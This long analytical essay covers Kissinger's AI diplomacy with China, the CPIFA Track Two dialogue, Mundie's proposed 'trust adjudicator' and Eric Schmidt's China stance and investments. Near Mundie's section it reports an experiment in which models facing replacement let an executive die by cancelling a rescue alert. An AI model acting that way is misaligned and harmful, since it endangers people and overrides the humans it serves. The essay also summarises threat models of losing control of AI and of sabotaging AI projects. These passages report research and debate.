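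The ministry's half sentence is good evidence that AI came up in Kissinger's meeting with Wang, because the ministry had no obvious reason to invent it. It also shows that Beijing was content for the public to connect Kissinger's visit with AI. It doesn't show who raised the subject, how long they spent on it or whether anyone proposed anything. Kissinger very likely raised it himself, but that is a guess based on how he had spent the previous two years.

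The readout of the Xi meeting doesn't mention AI, but that is only weak evidence that the two men didn't discuss it. The readout doesn't mention Ukraine either, although Kissinger had discussed the war with Wang a day earlier. The text is short and keeps to history, compliments and the general state of relations. The ministry may have dropped every specific topic, or Xi may have left such topics to Wang.

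The exact wording is also unreliable. In the ministry's English text, Kissinger says it is "important to abide by" the principles of the Shanghai Communiqué, while in Xinhua's he says it is "imperative to maintain" them. The ministry quotes him as calling the relationship "vital to peace and prosperity", whereas Hong Kong Free Press quoted him as saying that it would be "central to the peace in the world". Some of these versions were presumably translated back into English from a Chinese summary of his remarks. The gist is the same in all of them, but if a readout had contained a sentence by Kissinger on AI, it would have been unwise to base an argument on its phrasing.

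A readout like this can show that a meeting took place, who attended and what the host wanted people to hear. There was no American readout to compare it with. The State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, said he had no further updates on the trip.

### What Kissinger told Xi about AI

Schmidt, Mundie and Allison are the people most likely to know what Kissinger proposed to Xi about AI and how Xi responded, but none of them seems to have published an account.

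Members of Kissinger's circle have had plenty of opportunities to describe Xi's response. When Schmidt spoke at the Nixon Library in March 2025 about his work with Kissinger, the Nixon Foundation's summary mentioned the arms limitation talks he had wanted, but not Xi's response to the idea. In *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, a TIME essay marking the second anniversary of Kissinger's death, Schmidt (2025) recalled his friend's view that AI could be as consequential as nuclear weapons and "even less predictable", and then discussed the risks of newer models, but did not mention the meeting with Xi.

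Schmidt and Allison also appeared together at Harvard in November 2024 and December 2025. At the first event, they said they thought the two countries could agree, despite their distrust, that people should make the decisions to use weapons and keep strict control of AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). They also thought the countries could use AI together against climate change. They considered a ban on weapons that decide for themselves the most obvious restriction. These proposals show what Kissinger's circle wanted from Beijing a year after his death, but the published summary does not link any of them to his conversation with Xi.

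Schmidt's remark at the second event is a reason to treat any future recollections of the visit with care. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (Brown and Rudavsky, 2025) reports him telling the audience that Kissinger had foreseen the question of what it means to be human in the age of AI "20 years ago when we started working on this". That would be about 2005, a decade before the conference where Kissinger, by his own account, first took an interest in AI. Schmidt made the remark in passing, and perhaps he was thinking of their friendship as a whole, but a similar slip would matter in an account of who said what to Xi.

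In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published twelve weeks after the visit, Kissinger and Allison wrote that they expected a "highly productive discussion" between the United States and China, based on their talks with "key scientists in both governments". They did not cite Xi, although any encouragement he gave Kissinger in July would have been a much better reason for confidence than the scientists' opinions. But Kissinger could hardly have expected another private conversation with Xi if he had published the first, so his silence is only weak evidence about whether Xi encouraged him.

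Kissinger's public statements are a fair guide to what he would have wanted to propose, though not to how Xi answered. Eight months before the visit, he had set out what he wanted Biden to tell Xi about AI. In May 2023 he told The Economist that the two countries had "convinced themselves that the other represents a strategic danger", as Fortune reported. He is unlikely to have said something quite different in Beijing.

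A tribute from Peking University recalls that Kissinger was willing to coordinate the American side of nongovernmental dialogues, and dates this to "more than a month" before the San Francisco summit of mid-November. The timing fits his meeting in New York on 11 October with Wang Jisi, a prominent Peking University scholar of international relations. *Prof. Wang Jisi Meets with Dr. Henry Kissinger* (Hu, 2023), the university's short notice of that meeting, lists US–China relations, the Middle East and "other issues". If the tribute refers to that conversation, and if the dialogues it mentions were about AI, as the context suggests, then AI was among the "other issues" that the notice did not name.

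### Private guests and serving officials

Kissinger met China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, after the US Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, had been refused a meeting. In June 2023, Beijing would not let Li meet Austin at a forum in Singapore, citing the sanctions the US had imposed on Li in 2018 for buying arms from Russia. Washington said the sanctions did not prevent a meeting. Miller said that Austin could meet Li and that, as far as he understood, Kissinger had violated nothing. Kirby called it "unfortunate that a private citizen can meet with the defense minister" when the US government could not.

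Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Bloomberg that Beijing was using the meeting to present the US government's position as the cause of the breakdown in military contacts. It was showing that Li would talk to someone it considered friendly and reasonable. On her reading, Li met Kissinger partly because Li would not meet Austin, a reason that had little to do with what Kissinger might say about AI or anything else.

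The clearest difference between Kissinger's access and that of American officials was his meeting with Xi. Neither Janet Yellen, the Treasury Secretary, who visited Beijing earlier in July, nor John Kerry, the climate envoy, who left the day before Kissinger's audience, had seen Xi. One of the main findings in the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, July 27, 2023* (2023) was that higher-ranking Chinese officials had met Kissinger than had met Kerry. This is true only because Kissinger met Xi. Kerry met the premier, Li Qiang, according to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China’s top diplomat as Kerry wraps up climate talks* (2023), and the premier outranks both Wang and the defense minister.

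Serving officials could also reach Xi, who had received Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, in June. CNN noted that Xi sat at the head of a table for Blinken and his delegation, but faced Kissinger across a small tea table. Xi had also met Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, a few days before Blinken, and the two sat side by side. The BBC overlooked this meeting when it wrote that Kissinger and Blinken were the only Americans Xi had met in recent weeks. In the same week as Kissinger's visit, Xi also received Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, whose successor was expanding military ties with Washington.

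Xi gave Gates and Duterte the same friendly seating, though neither had come to propose AI arms control. This was how he treated well-disposed visitors who held no office, at a time when he was getting little from their governments. In an article carried by The San Juan Daily Star, Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, said Kissinger's visit reflected Beijing's "anxiety" about influencing American policy elites. Chinese scholars openly regarded Kissinger as a messenger. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that Wang had used the talks to tell the Biden administration that containing China would fail. American hawks described this way of going around the government more harshly.

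Kissinger's usefulness as a messenger also depended on his position in Washington, which was weaker than his position in Beijing. In a 2022 interview he acknowledged that he had not heard from Biden since Biden took office, although every other president since Nixon had invited him to the White House. He could still reach officials. Miller noted that he had briefed them after earlier conversations in China, and Kirby said that the White House looked forward to hearing from him. Whatever Xi or Wang told him about AI could therefore have reached the administration within days, but there is no public record of whether it did.

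Analysts outside China mostly expected little from the visit. George Magnus of Oxford University's China Centre doubted that it would lead to anything of "substance". James Zimmerman, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing, called it "nostalgia at best". Wen-ti Sung, a political scientist at the Australian National University, told the BBC that Beijing might make "token gestures of goodwill" to thank Kissinger and raise his standing, but that its own interests would decide the fundamentals. None of them was talking about AI, but Sung's prediction leaves some room for Kissinger's project, because Beijing could easily agree to hold talks on AI as a gesture of goodwill, though it would find it much harder to accept limits on Chinese AI for the same reason.

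### After Kissinger

Beijing had no obvious replacement for Kissinger. Zhou Zhixing, a Chinese political commentator, wrote during the visit that Xi's reliance on old friends showed how badly Beijing had failed to connect with younger American experts on China, many of whom had studied and worked there and spoke the language. He added that China lacked a comparable generation of its own. Magnus thought Beijing would like nothing better than "a new 21st century Kissinger".

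Four months after Kissinger's death on 29 November 2023, Allison spent nine days in Beijing. He met Wang Yi, by then foreign minister again, one-on-one on 26 March 2024, and saw Xi the following day with a group of American business executives, as Madduri, Nakoulima and Yu reported. He told The Harvard Crimson that he had gone in his "personal capacity". Biden and Xi spoke by telephone the following week, for the first time since their San Francisco meeting. There is no sign that Allison had a part in the call. The dates are suggestively close, but presidents' calls take a good deal of preparation.

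The circle had therefore kept its access to the top of the Chinese government without Kissinger, though on different terms. Xi had received Kissinger as the guest of honor, in a villa chosen for its memories. Allison met Xi alongside executives with business interests in China, which would have been an awkward setting for an arms control proposal. It isn't clear whether he raised AI with either Xi or Wang. His meeting with Wang was the better opportunity, since Wang had already discussed AI with Kissinger and had attended Kissinger's last conversation with Xi.

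## The closed dialogue chaired by Craig Mundie and Larry Summers

The China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue was one channel between Kissinger's circle and Beijing that definitely dealt with AI. It met by video on 7 August 2024 and again on 28 February 2025. Mundie and Summers co-chaired the American delegation, and Wang Chao, the president of CPIFA, chaired the Chinese one.

CPIFA counted these as the second and third meetings, so the first must have taken place before August 2024, but its readouts don't give the date. Two American sources confirm that the dialogue exists. PEN America's *Craig Mundie* (2025), a notice for a book event that April, describes him as co-chairing "a Track II dialogue with China on Artificial Intelligence". In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a New York Times column from later that year, Friedman also wrote that Mundie belonged to a dialogue of American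 and Chinese experts on AI. The dialogue therefore probably continued after its third meeting, though neither source mentions a fourth.

### What CPIFA disclosed

CPIFA published a five-sentence readout of the second meeting (2024) almost four weeks later. Its only description of the conversation is that the two sides had "candid and in-depth discussions on AI".

CPIFA's readout of the third meeting (2025) is fuller, naming seven Chinese members besides Wang and giving the topic as "Current Risks in AI Governance and Proposed Recommendations". The two sides agreed that AI governance was very important and deserved "serious study and proper management", and they wanted to keep talking. The topic implies that somebody proposed recommendations, but CPIFA published none. It also did not say who paid for the dialogue or whether either delegation reported to its government.

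CPIFA named no Americans except the co-chairs. Both readouts describe the others as "a rotating set of leaders with extensive experience in government and private industry". The wording is identical, so the American side may well have supplied or approved it. If the membership did rotate, Mundie and Summers were the only Americans certain to have heard what the Chinese delegation said at the previous meeting. Schmidt or Allison may have taken part, but the readouts don't show whether either did.

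Other unofficial dialogues are less secretive. The digital economy dialogue that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund is also off the record. But after its eighth round, held over four days in Beijing in October 2025, the organizers published a joint text and a list of both delegations. They also disclosed that the participants had discussed semiconductors, one of the most sensitive subjects between the two countries. Brookings names the foundations that fund its dialogue with Tsinghua.

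There are reasonable arguments for publishing less. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who took part in several unofficial AI discussions in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly about sensitive issues when they don't have to reach a public consensus. An American executive might also prefer not to appear on a Chinese institute's website. But because of this secrecy, outsiders can't trace an idea from the dialogue to a government, so they have no good basis for judging whether the dialogue is useful.

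Meeting by video probably limited the dialogue too. The military AI group that met in Thailand had time for role-plays and long arguments over definitions. On a video call, participants have little chance to talk privately between sessions and have to assume that someone may be recording.

### The two delegations

CPIFA is less independent of the Chinese government than an American think tank is of Washington. It was founded in December 1949, when Zhou Enlai wanted a body for "people's diplomacy" that could deal with foreign politicians and scholars, including those whose governments did not recognize the new state. It works under the guidance of the Foreign Ministry, and retired senior diplomats usually lead it. Wang, a former vice foreign minister, could easily have passed an account of the dialogue to the ministry.

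Several of the Chinese members CPIFA named for the third meeting also had close ties to the state. Cui Tiankai was ambassador to Washington from 2013 to 2021 and now advises CPIFA's council. Jiang Xiaojuan is a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, has chaired the expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. Zeng Yi, who directs a center for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has served on the same committee.

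The others were Hu Guoping, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China; Liang Zhixiang, a senior vice president of the search and AI company Baidu; and Mei Tao, the founder of the start-up HiDream.ai. CPIFA's list, which it did not claim was complete, included nobody from DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model had startled American investors a month earlier. If DeepSeek was absent, the Americans did not hear from the company they would have most wanted to ask about.

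Mundie has made public only one impression of Chinese opinion. He told Friedman that he often senses more worry about AI's dangers among the Chinese than among many people in American industry or government. If he was thinking of the dialogue, he was comparing an unusual group of Chinese with Americans who build AI or want to win the AI race. Three of the seven members CPIFA named had led centers for the governance of science or AI, and worrying about AI is a large part of such a job.

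His impression has some support from elsewhere. Shanahan, the retired general, told NPR that Chinese participants in his own dialogue had begun saying that they knew they were behind in some areas but thought AI too important not to discuss. However, NPR also reported that the American side tends to focus on cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control over AI, while the Chinese side is more concerned with regime stability and self-reliance in hardware.

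In its readouts, CPIFA introduced the American co-chairs by jobs they no longer held, Mundie's at Microsoft and Summers's as Treasury Secretary and director of the National Economic Council. It did not mention that both had ties to OpenAI, which neither man was hiding. *Book Launch* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies page for an event held in December, between the two meetings, lists Mundie as an adviser to OpenAI. Summers had joined OpenAI's board in November 2023, and Joseph Walker introduced him as a director of the company in the interview *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution*.

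These ties would have helped both men understand what the most advanced models could do. But OpenAI competes with Baidu and has its own interest in any rules the two countries adopt. There is no evidence that either man used the dialogue on OpenAI's behalf. Still, it is odd that both leaders of the American side had roles at the same AI company, because Kissinger and Allison had warned that such companies would give too little weight to national interests.

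It is harder to tell how well connected the co-chairs were in Washington. Summers had served under Presidents Clinton and Obama. Mundie had advised three administrations on telecommunications security and spent eight years on Obama's science council, according to PEN America. By the third meeting, Trump had been back in office for less than six weeks and most of the officials Summers had worked with were gone, so he may have had few former colleagues left to listen to him. Some of the unnamed Americans may have had better connections.

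Summers withdrew from public roles in late 2025. CPIFA's readout of the third meeting predates his withdrawal, so it doesn't show whether he also gave up the co-chair role. It is safer to describe him as co-chair of the 2024 and 2025 meetings than as the current co-chair.

### Whether it came from Kissinger's visit

In October 2023, Kissinger and Allison asked Biden and Xi to create an advisory group of AI scientists and others from both countries, modeled on Track II. In August 2024, a dialogue of roughly that kind held its second meeting, with Mundie, who had been working with Kissinger on *Genesis*, co-chairing the American side. Kissinger may have arranged the dialogue while in Beijing in July 2023, and his friends may have kept it going after he died, but these events don't establish either.

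Kissinger had earlier co-chaired a similar dialogue with Tang Jiaxuan, the former state councillor, which Beijing Review credits with starting a continuous series of unofficial exchanges between the two countries. Peking University recalls that in the autumn of 2023 he was willing to coordinate the American side of nongovernmental dialogues. This is also consistent with such a role, but the account concerns a conversation with a Peking University scholar and does not mention CPIFA.

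None of the published descriptions of the dialogue connects it to Kissinger. CPIFA's two readouts don't mention him, although Chinese institutions are usually glad to invoke him. PEN America's notice mentions both the dialogue and the book with Kissinger but doesn't link them. Schmidt spoke at the Nixon Library four days after the third meeting, but the summary of his talk in the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) doesn't mention the dialogue. These texts are all short and the dialogue was meant to be confidential, so the omissions are only weak evidence against a connection.

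Another possible origin is the summit of November 2023. Once Biden and Xi had endorsed official talks on AI, CPIFA had a good reason to set up an unofficial channel alongside them, and Mundie would have been an obvious person to invite, even without a suggestion from Kissinger. A first meeting before the summit would point toward Kissinger, while a later one would fit either origin. For now, it is plausible that the dialogue grew out of Kissinger's visit, and Mundie could probably confirm whether it did.

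### Mundie's "trust adjudicator"

Mundie has been much more open about what he wants the two countries to do. The fullest account is in Friedman's 2025 column, which "relied heavily" on him. Friedman and Mundie start from trade, whereas Kissinger usually started from war. They expect almost every product to contain AI that constantly collects data, so they think each government will come to distrust the other's exports as Washington distrusts TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Friedman's example is an artificial hip, designed in China, that learns from the patient's movements. He would not have one fitted unless the two countries had agreed on the ethics built into it. In March 2025 he told economists in Beijing that he had dreamed of a future in which America could sell China only soybeans and China could sell America only soy sauce.

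To prevent this, Mundie wants every AI system that the two countries build to contain a "trust adjudicator", an independent layer that checks each action before the system carries it out, whether a person ordered the action or the system chose it. The adjudicator would first apply written law. Both countries prohibit murder, theft and fraud, and neither would have to adopt the other's legal code. Where no law applied, the adjudicator would use what Mundie calls *doxa*, a Greek term for a community's common beliefs, such as honesty and respect for human life. The adjudicator would itself be an AI, because Mundie thinks people are too slow to supervise these systems.

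About six months before the column appeared, Mundie and some colleagues tried to teach a large language model this kind of common morality. They used 200 fables from two countries to train it in basic moral reasoning. Friedman says the experiment was small and that, according to Mundie, it showed promise, but he doesn't name the countries or give any results.

Mundie proposes that Washington and Beijing negotiate through three working groups, the way he says the United States and the Soviet Union approached nuclear arms control. One would work out how to apply the adjudicator to different models, another would draft laws and regulations, and the third would bring in other countries. Any country that wanted to trade with the two powers or connect to their AI systems would have to comply.

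The plan is closer to a product standard than to arms control, Mundie's term for it. Nobody would have to count chips or models. It also partly addresses a problem Allison left open, that Washington seemed unable to limit its own AI companies. Governments often keep products out of their markets, and a company that wants to sell in both countries would have a commercial reason to install the adjudicator.

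The adjudicator would attract the same suspicion it is supposed to remove, because whoever writes it could use it for spying or sabotage. A component inside every device that checks each action in advance and can block it would be far better suited to those purposes than TikTok. The two countries could write it together and inspect each other's versions, but a manufacturer could alter it in the next update. Lamberth and Scharre raised the same objection to inspecting military software.

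The legal part is also harder than Friedman's examples of murder and theft suggest, because China punishes political speech that American law protects. Friedman wants AI to obey the rules of its host country wherever its developers are, so an American product in China would presumably have to enforce Chinese censorship. American companies might accept that in order to sell there, but it would be hard to present to Congress as a shared standard of ethics.

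The adjudicator also wouldn't stop the people Friedman fears most. He warns that criminals and terrorists will use open-source models, but anyone who can modify a model can probably remove its adjudicator. The trade zone could keep out a Chinese artificial hip or an American car that didn't comply, but not a model that people can download as a file.

Friedman quotes a Bloomberg report on an experiment that supports the idea of an outside check but makes the fables look less promising. Researchers working with Anthropic told leading models that an executive was about to replace them, and then that he was unconscious in a server room with lethal levels of heat and oxygen. The models could cancel the rescue alert but were instructed to cancel only false alarms. More than half canceled it, and one model's output called this "a clear strategic necessity". A model might learn from a fable that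 letting a man die is wrong and still let him die, so a useful test would have to measure its actions as well as its reasoning. Friedman concedes that the whole project may be impossible.

flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a hostile post on a personal blog, accuses Friedman of relying on a "tutor" whose claims he can't evaluate, and of proposing cooperation in the same week that Washington was restricting chip exports to China. The complaint about the tutor has some force, because Mundie supplies most of the technical argument in the 2025 column and Friedman doesn't test it against anyone who disagrees. The complaint about chips repeats the one *The Strategist* made about Kissinger and Allison's proposal, and Allison's partial reply from the Cold War applies to both.

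Friedman and Mundie have since turned to a more immediate danger, AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a New York Times column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Friedman argued that the two countries could no longer put off working together on it. Mundie acknowledged in the column that each had for years planted malware in the other's systems and stolen its information. That history makes cooperation on cybersecurity awkward, but the two countries would need to agree on much less than the adjudicator requires. They could warn each other about a dangerous software flaw without settling whose laws or fables an AI should follow. Fixing such flaws was also one of the two topics on which the former officials in Kimmel's poll thought government talks were likely to be productive.

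## Eric Schmidt's public positions and business interests

In public, Mundie has mostly argued for cooperation with China. Schmidt has too, but he has also spent years and a lot of his own money helping the United States compete with China. In November 2019, he did both within three weeks. His large investments in AI and defense make it even harder to tell what he believes.

### Chairing the commission

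When Schmidt ran Google, he wanted it to stay in China even after a major cyberattack on the company in 2009, because he thought staying would "help China to be more open". He lost the argument, and Google moved its Chinese operations to Hong Kong. In *The Bridge Builder*, Northrop (2022) places Schmidt's change of view between 2018 and 2021. For most of that time, Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense.

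In an August 2019 email, Schmidt told the commission's staff that some of the most innovative uses of AI would appear first in China because of its lack of regulation and its large, forgiving market for start-ups. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the email by suing the commission (EPIC, 2021). On 5 November, Schmidt and his vice chairman sent Congress an interim report about "strategic competition with China", and two weeks later he flew to Beijing.

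*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published by the Tech Transparency Project in April 2024, first described how Schmidt prepared for the trip. It draws on emails the watchdog obtained through a freedom-of-information request. In September 2019, an employee of Schmidt Futures, his private venture fund, asked the commission's director of research whom Schmidt might meet about AI "in a personal capacity". The director was "happy to help out". The employee then assigned several tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing.

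Federal rules barred Schmidt, as a special government employee, from using his subordinates' official time for private purposes. The released emails raise an ethics question because they show that his private office asked for help and a government employee offered it. They don't settle the question, since they omit the names of the people who received the tasks and don't show what the commission's staff recommended.

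In Beijing, Schmidt dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who was investing in Chinese AI start-ups. He also appeared with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. A House committee later investigated Shen's firm over investments in Chinese companies that the committee linked to human rights abuses and military modernization. Schmidt met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and he and Kissinger joined her at a separate event.

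According to a summary by a center at Tsinghua University, Schmidt told Fu that the United States "should not treat China as an enemy, but as a competitor", and should allow it to develop AI. Calling China a competitor fits what he had just told Congress. The rest is harder to reconcile with his record, because he has since said that while on the commission he worked hard with the first Trump administration and then Biden's to limit China's access to advanced chips. Fu's side wrote the summary, though, and may have made Schmidt sound more accommodating than he was.

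That same year, a foundation controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder, a fund that passes money to the Chinese investment firm Hillhouse Capital. The Tech Transparency Project listed Alibaba and Baidu among the resulting holdings. A Hillhouse spokesperson told Quartz that the portfolio contained no Chinese AI companies and had never had exposure to "pure AI companies". Both accounts could be true, since Alibaba and Baidu develop AI but it is not their main business.

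Schmidt has not answered these findings directly. His AI think tank declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project, Schmidt Futures did not respond, and neither he nor the fund had replied to Quartz when it published. His spokesperson did comment on different investments in 2023. When Bloomberg reported that another family foundation held shares in Tencent and Alibaba, the spokesperson said a third-party manager had made the decisions.

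The commission's final report, published in 2021, mentioned China more than 600 times in 750 pages, although Congress had not mentioned China in the commission's mandate. The commissioners warned that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They recommended that the Pentagon spend $8 billion a year on AI research, with another $32 billion a year in non-defense funding, and they opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. By June 2022, 54 pieces of legislation that the commission wrote had become law.

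Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford, told Northrop that there was "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities" and that he expected the American lead to last. The commission's forecast has been more accurate than Ding's because China, though it has not overtaken the United States, has come much closer than he expected.

### Investments in AI and defense

When the commission closed, Schmidt continued its work through a private organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), and about a dozen of the commission's staff moved with him. He modeled SCSP on a study project that Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller had set up in the 1950s in response to the Cold War. Ylli Bajraktari, who directed the commission's staff and then SCSP, said Schmidt and Kissinger liked the earlier project's "focus on a competitor". Kissinger lent his name to SCSP, so he too was helping the United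 States compete with China while he pressed for talks.

Schmidt did not want Washington to slow American companies down. In December 2021 he suggested that the government "wait until something bad happens" before working out how to regulate AI, and argued that China was not holding back. Prakash (2023) reported that he also opposed the six-month pause that Musk and others called for in 2023, because he thought it would benefit China. Kissinger and Allison rejected a pause too, but they called for mandatory tests before release, which was nearly the opposite of Schmidt's 2021 suggestion.

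His holdings gave him reasons to favor light regulation and public spending on AI. In 2022 he owned about $5.3 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Northrop. He chaired SandboxAQ, an AI company that had spun off from Google, and had invested in another, Abacus.AI. He also sat on the board of Rebellion Defense, which sold AI to the military and had won a $1.5 million Air Force contract. EPIC (2021) found that his ethics disclosure form for the commission was 38 pages long, when such forms are usually a dozen at most.

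Northrop found no evidence that any of these companies had received special treatment. An SCSP spokesperson told her that the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and would recuse themselves if they saw a conflict. *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, argued that Schmidt and his team also stood to gain from the CHIPS Act, which grew out of the commission's proposals and put more than $50 billion into the American semiconductor industry. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements".

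Schmidt has been open about some of these conflicts. At a conference the commission held in 2019, he introduced a Pentagon general and a Google executive by saying he worked "with, and for, both of them", and called this his conflict of interest.

His business interests have grown since then. He became chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space in March 2025, and he has said that he has a company in Ukraine and has started a data-center business. In October 2026, Fortune estimated his gain from Anthropic at $20 billion, equal to Northrop's estimate of his entire net worth four years earlier.

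### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Schmidt co-authored a plan in which the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the plan to nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers.

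Their argument begins with what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 copies of a system that could do world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year. The country that ran them might be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

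A rival government would have reason to fear the project whether it went well or badly. If the developers lost control of the AI, it could endanger every country. If they kept control, their government might gain a "strategic monopoly", a military lead so large that it cancelled out the rival's nuclear deterrent. That government might, for instance, use AI to find all the rival's submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rival to attack the project before knowing which would happen.

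The rival could start with espionage and then sabotage the project in secret. Insiders might tamper with the training data, or hackers might spoil a training run so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If that failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling system or power supply. It could then bomb the data center and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI.

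Protecting a project against all of this would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a large data center underground would take three to five times as long as a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data center would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. A government that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, so it would have little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already exists.

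They also suggest ways to keep it from turning into a war:

- Each government should make clear which actions it would answer with which kind of attack.
- Governments should improve their cyberweapons against AI projects, so that they are less tempted to use missiles.
- Developers should put large data centers far from cities.
- Rivals should agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the superpowers limited missile defenses in 1972.
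- Inspectors should distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. An AI system might do the inspecting and report only whether the site complied, so that no person saw its secrets.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but finds serious problems with it. Threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation, and they would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

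The plan also relies on both deterrence and covert sabotage, which are hard to combine. Deterrence works only if each side knows that the other is willing and able to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some cyberattacks partly because they leave few traces, and they point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. A government may therefore miss the warning in an act of sabotage, or blame an innocent rival for a software bug and retaliate.

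Governments can also tell more easily when to act under nuclear deterrence than under MAIM. A government knows when another country has launched missiles at it, but under MAIM it would have to judge from fragments of intelligence whether a rival's training run was about to become intolerable.

The plan recommends spying on and sabotaging Chinese laboratories, but it does not aim for an outright American victory. Hendrycks and his co-authors, including Schmidt, reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would not wait for it to succeed. They also reject a voluntary moratorium because neither side could verify it. They hope the threat of sabotage will give both governments a reason to accept inspections, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Kissinger and Allison wanted the American and Chinese leaders to start with talks, while Schmidt and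 his co-authors think the threat should come first because it makes talks worthwhile.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper Schmidt co-wrote, is unclear about whether China would be a partner in controlling chips or a target of the controls. It proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. But its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that illegally reroutes its chips to China.

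### From Shanghai to San Francisco

SCSP held its annual expo in Washington in early June 2025. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) described drones buzzing over technology executives and uniformed soldiers at the event. In late July, Schmidt spoke at the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025). Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, interviewed him there.

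According to the organizers' summary (WAIC, 2025), Schmidt said that the United States and China shared an interest in preventing war and keeping people in control of AI. He wanted them to discuss AI-controlled weapons and systems that copy themselves or learn on their own. He noted that many leading Chinese models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. He thought this made misuse easier, because users can remove the safeguards, but he advised against giving up openness.

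An independent report of the talk, *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (Tang, 2025), matches the organizers' account on the main points. Tang adds that Schmidt cited Kissinger's view that two sides with a common goal can reach an agreement. Schmidt reminded the audience that the United States and China had built their diplomatic relations from nothing, and suggested that they could build an AI alliance similarly. Four months earlier, he had recommended that governments improve their ability to hack each other's AI projects.

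That December, CGTN's *Former Google CEO urges closer China-U.S. ties despite systemic differences* (2025) reported that Schmidt had again urged China and the United States to work together. The two-sentence item omits where he made the appeal.

In early May 2026, more than nine months after Shanghai, Schmidt sounded less comfortable with Chinese open-weight models. He was speaking at SCSP's third expo, which ran from 7 to 9 May according to Events DC's *AI Expo for National Competitiveness*. SCSP (2026) posted the recording on 13 May, and it spread on Chinese social media on 25 June. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) correctly traced it to a May talk at SCSP's expo but called that the second expo, which Events DC's *SCSP AI+ Expo* dates to June 2025. Schmidt also mentions in the recording that DeepSeek had released V4 a week before, which fits the early May date.

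sozai.app's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a machine transcript of the talk, garbles some names but is clear enough on China. Schmidt said that he had strongly supported limits on chip sales, and that the policy was now "largely beginning to not work" because Chinese engineers had found ways to do more with weaker chips. He liked having real competitors. What he disliked was that China was spreading open-source models around the world that were "not controlled in any way by us". Somebody could add dangerous abilities to one, and nobody would know whom to call. With the big American models, he said, the police or the military could call the company.

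Schmidt thought the answer was an agreement among everyone who builds powerful models, but he recognized that it might fail. He compared it to the oil cartel OPEC because each member would be tempted to break the limits to get ahead. He welcomed the Trump administration's wish to start working on the problem.

In the same talk, Schmidt said that Kissinger had worried that competition in AI would cause instability and had "started a so-called track two dialogue, which continues" with the Chinese. Schmidt did not name the Chinese host or the American chairs, but the dialogue that Mundie and Summers chaired with CPIFA is the obvious candidate. His remark is the most direct statement from Kissinger's circle that Kissinger began such a channel. It makes a link between Kissinger and the CPIFA dialogue more likely, but doesn't show that Kissinger arranged the dialogue in Beijing in July 2023.

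On 22 October 2026, at a business summit in San Francisco, Schmidt said that China was about six months behind the United States in AI, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He expected most countries to end up using Chinese models, which were cheaper. He also said that China was not America's enemy and that the competition was not zero-sum. The state newspaper reported his remarks in a few lines of Chinese, so his exact wording is uncertain. They closely resemble what he had reportedly told Fu Ying seven years earlier.

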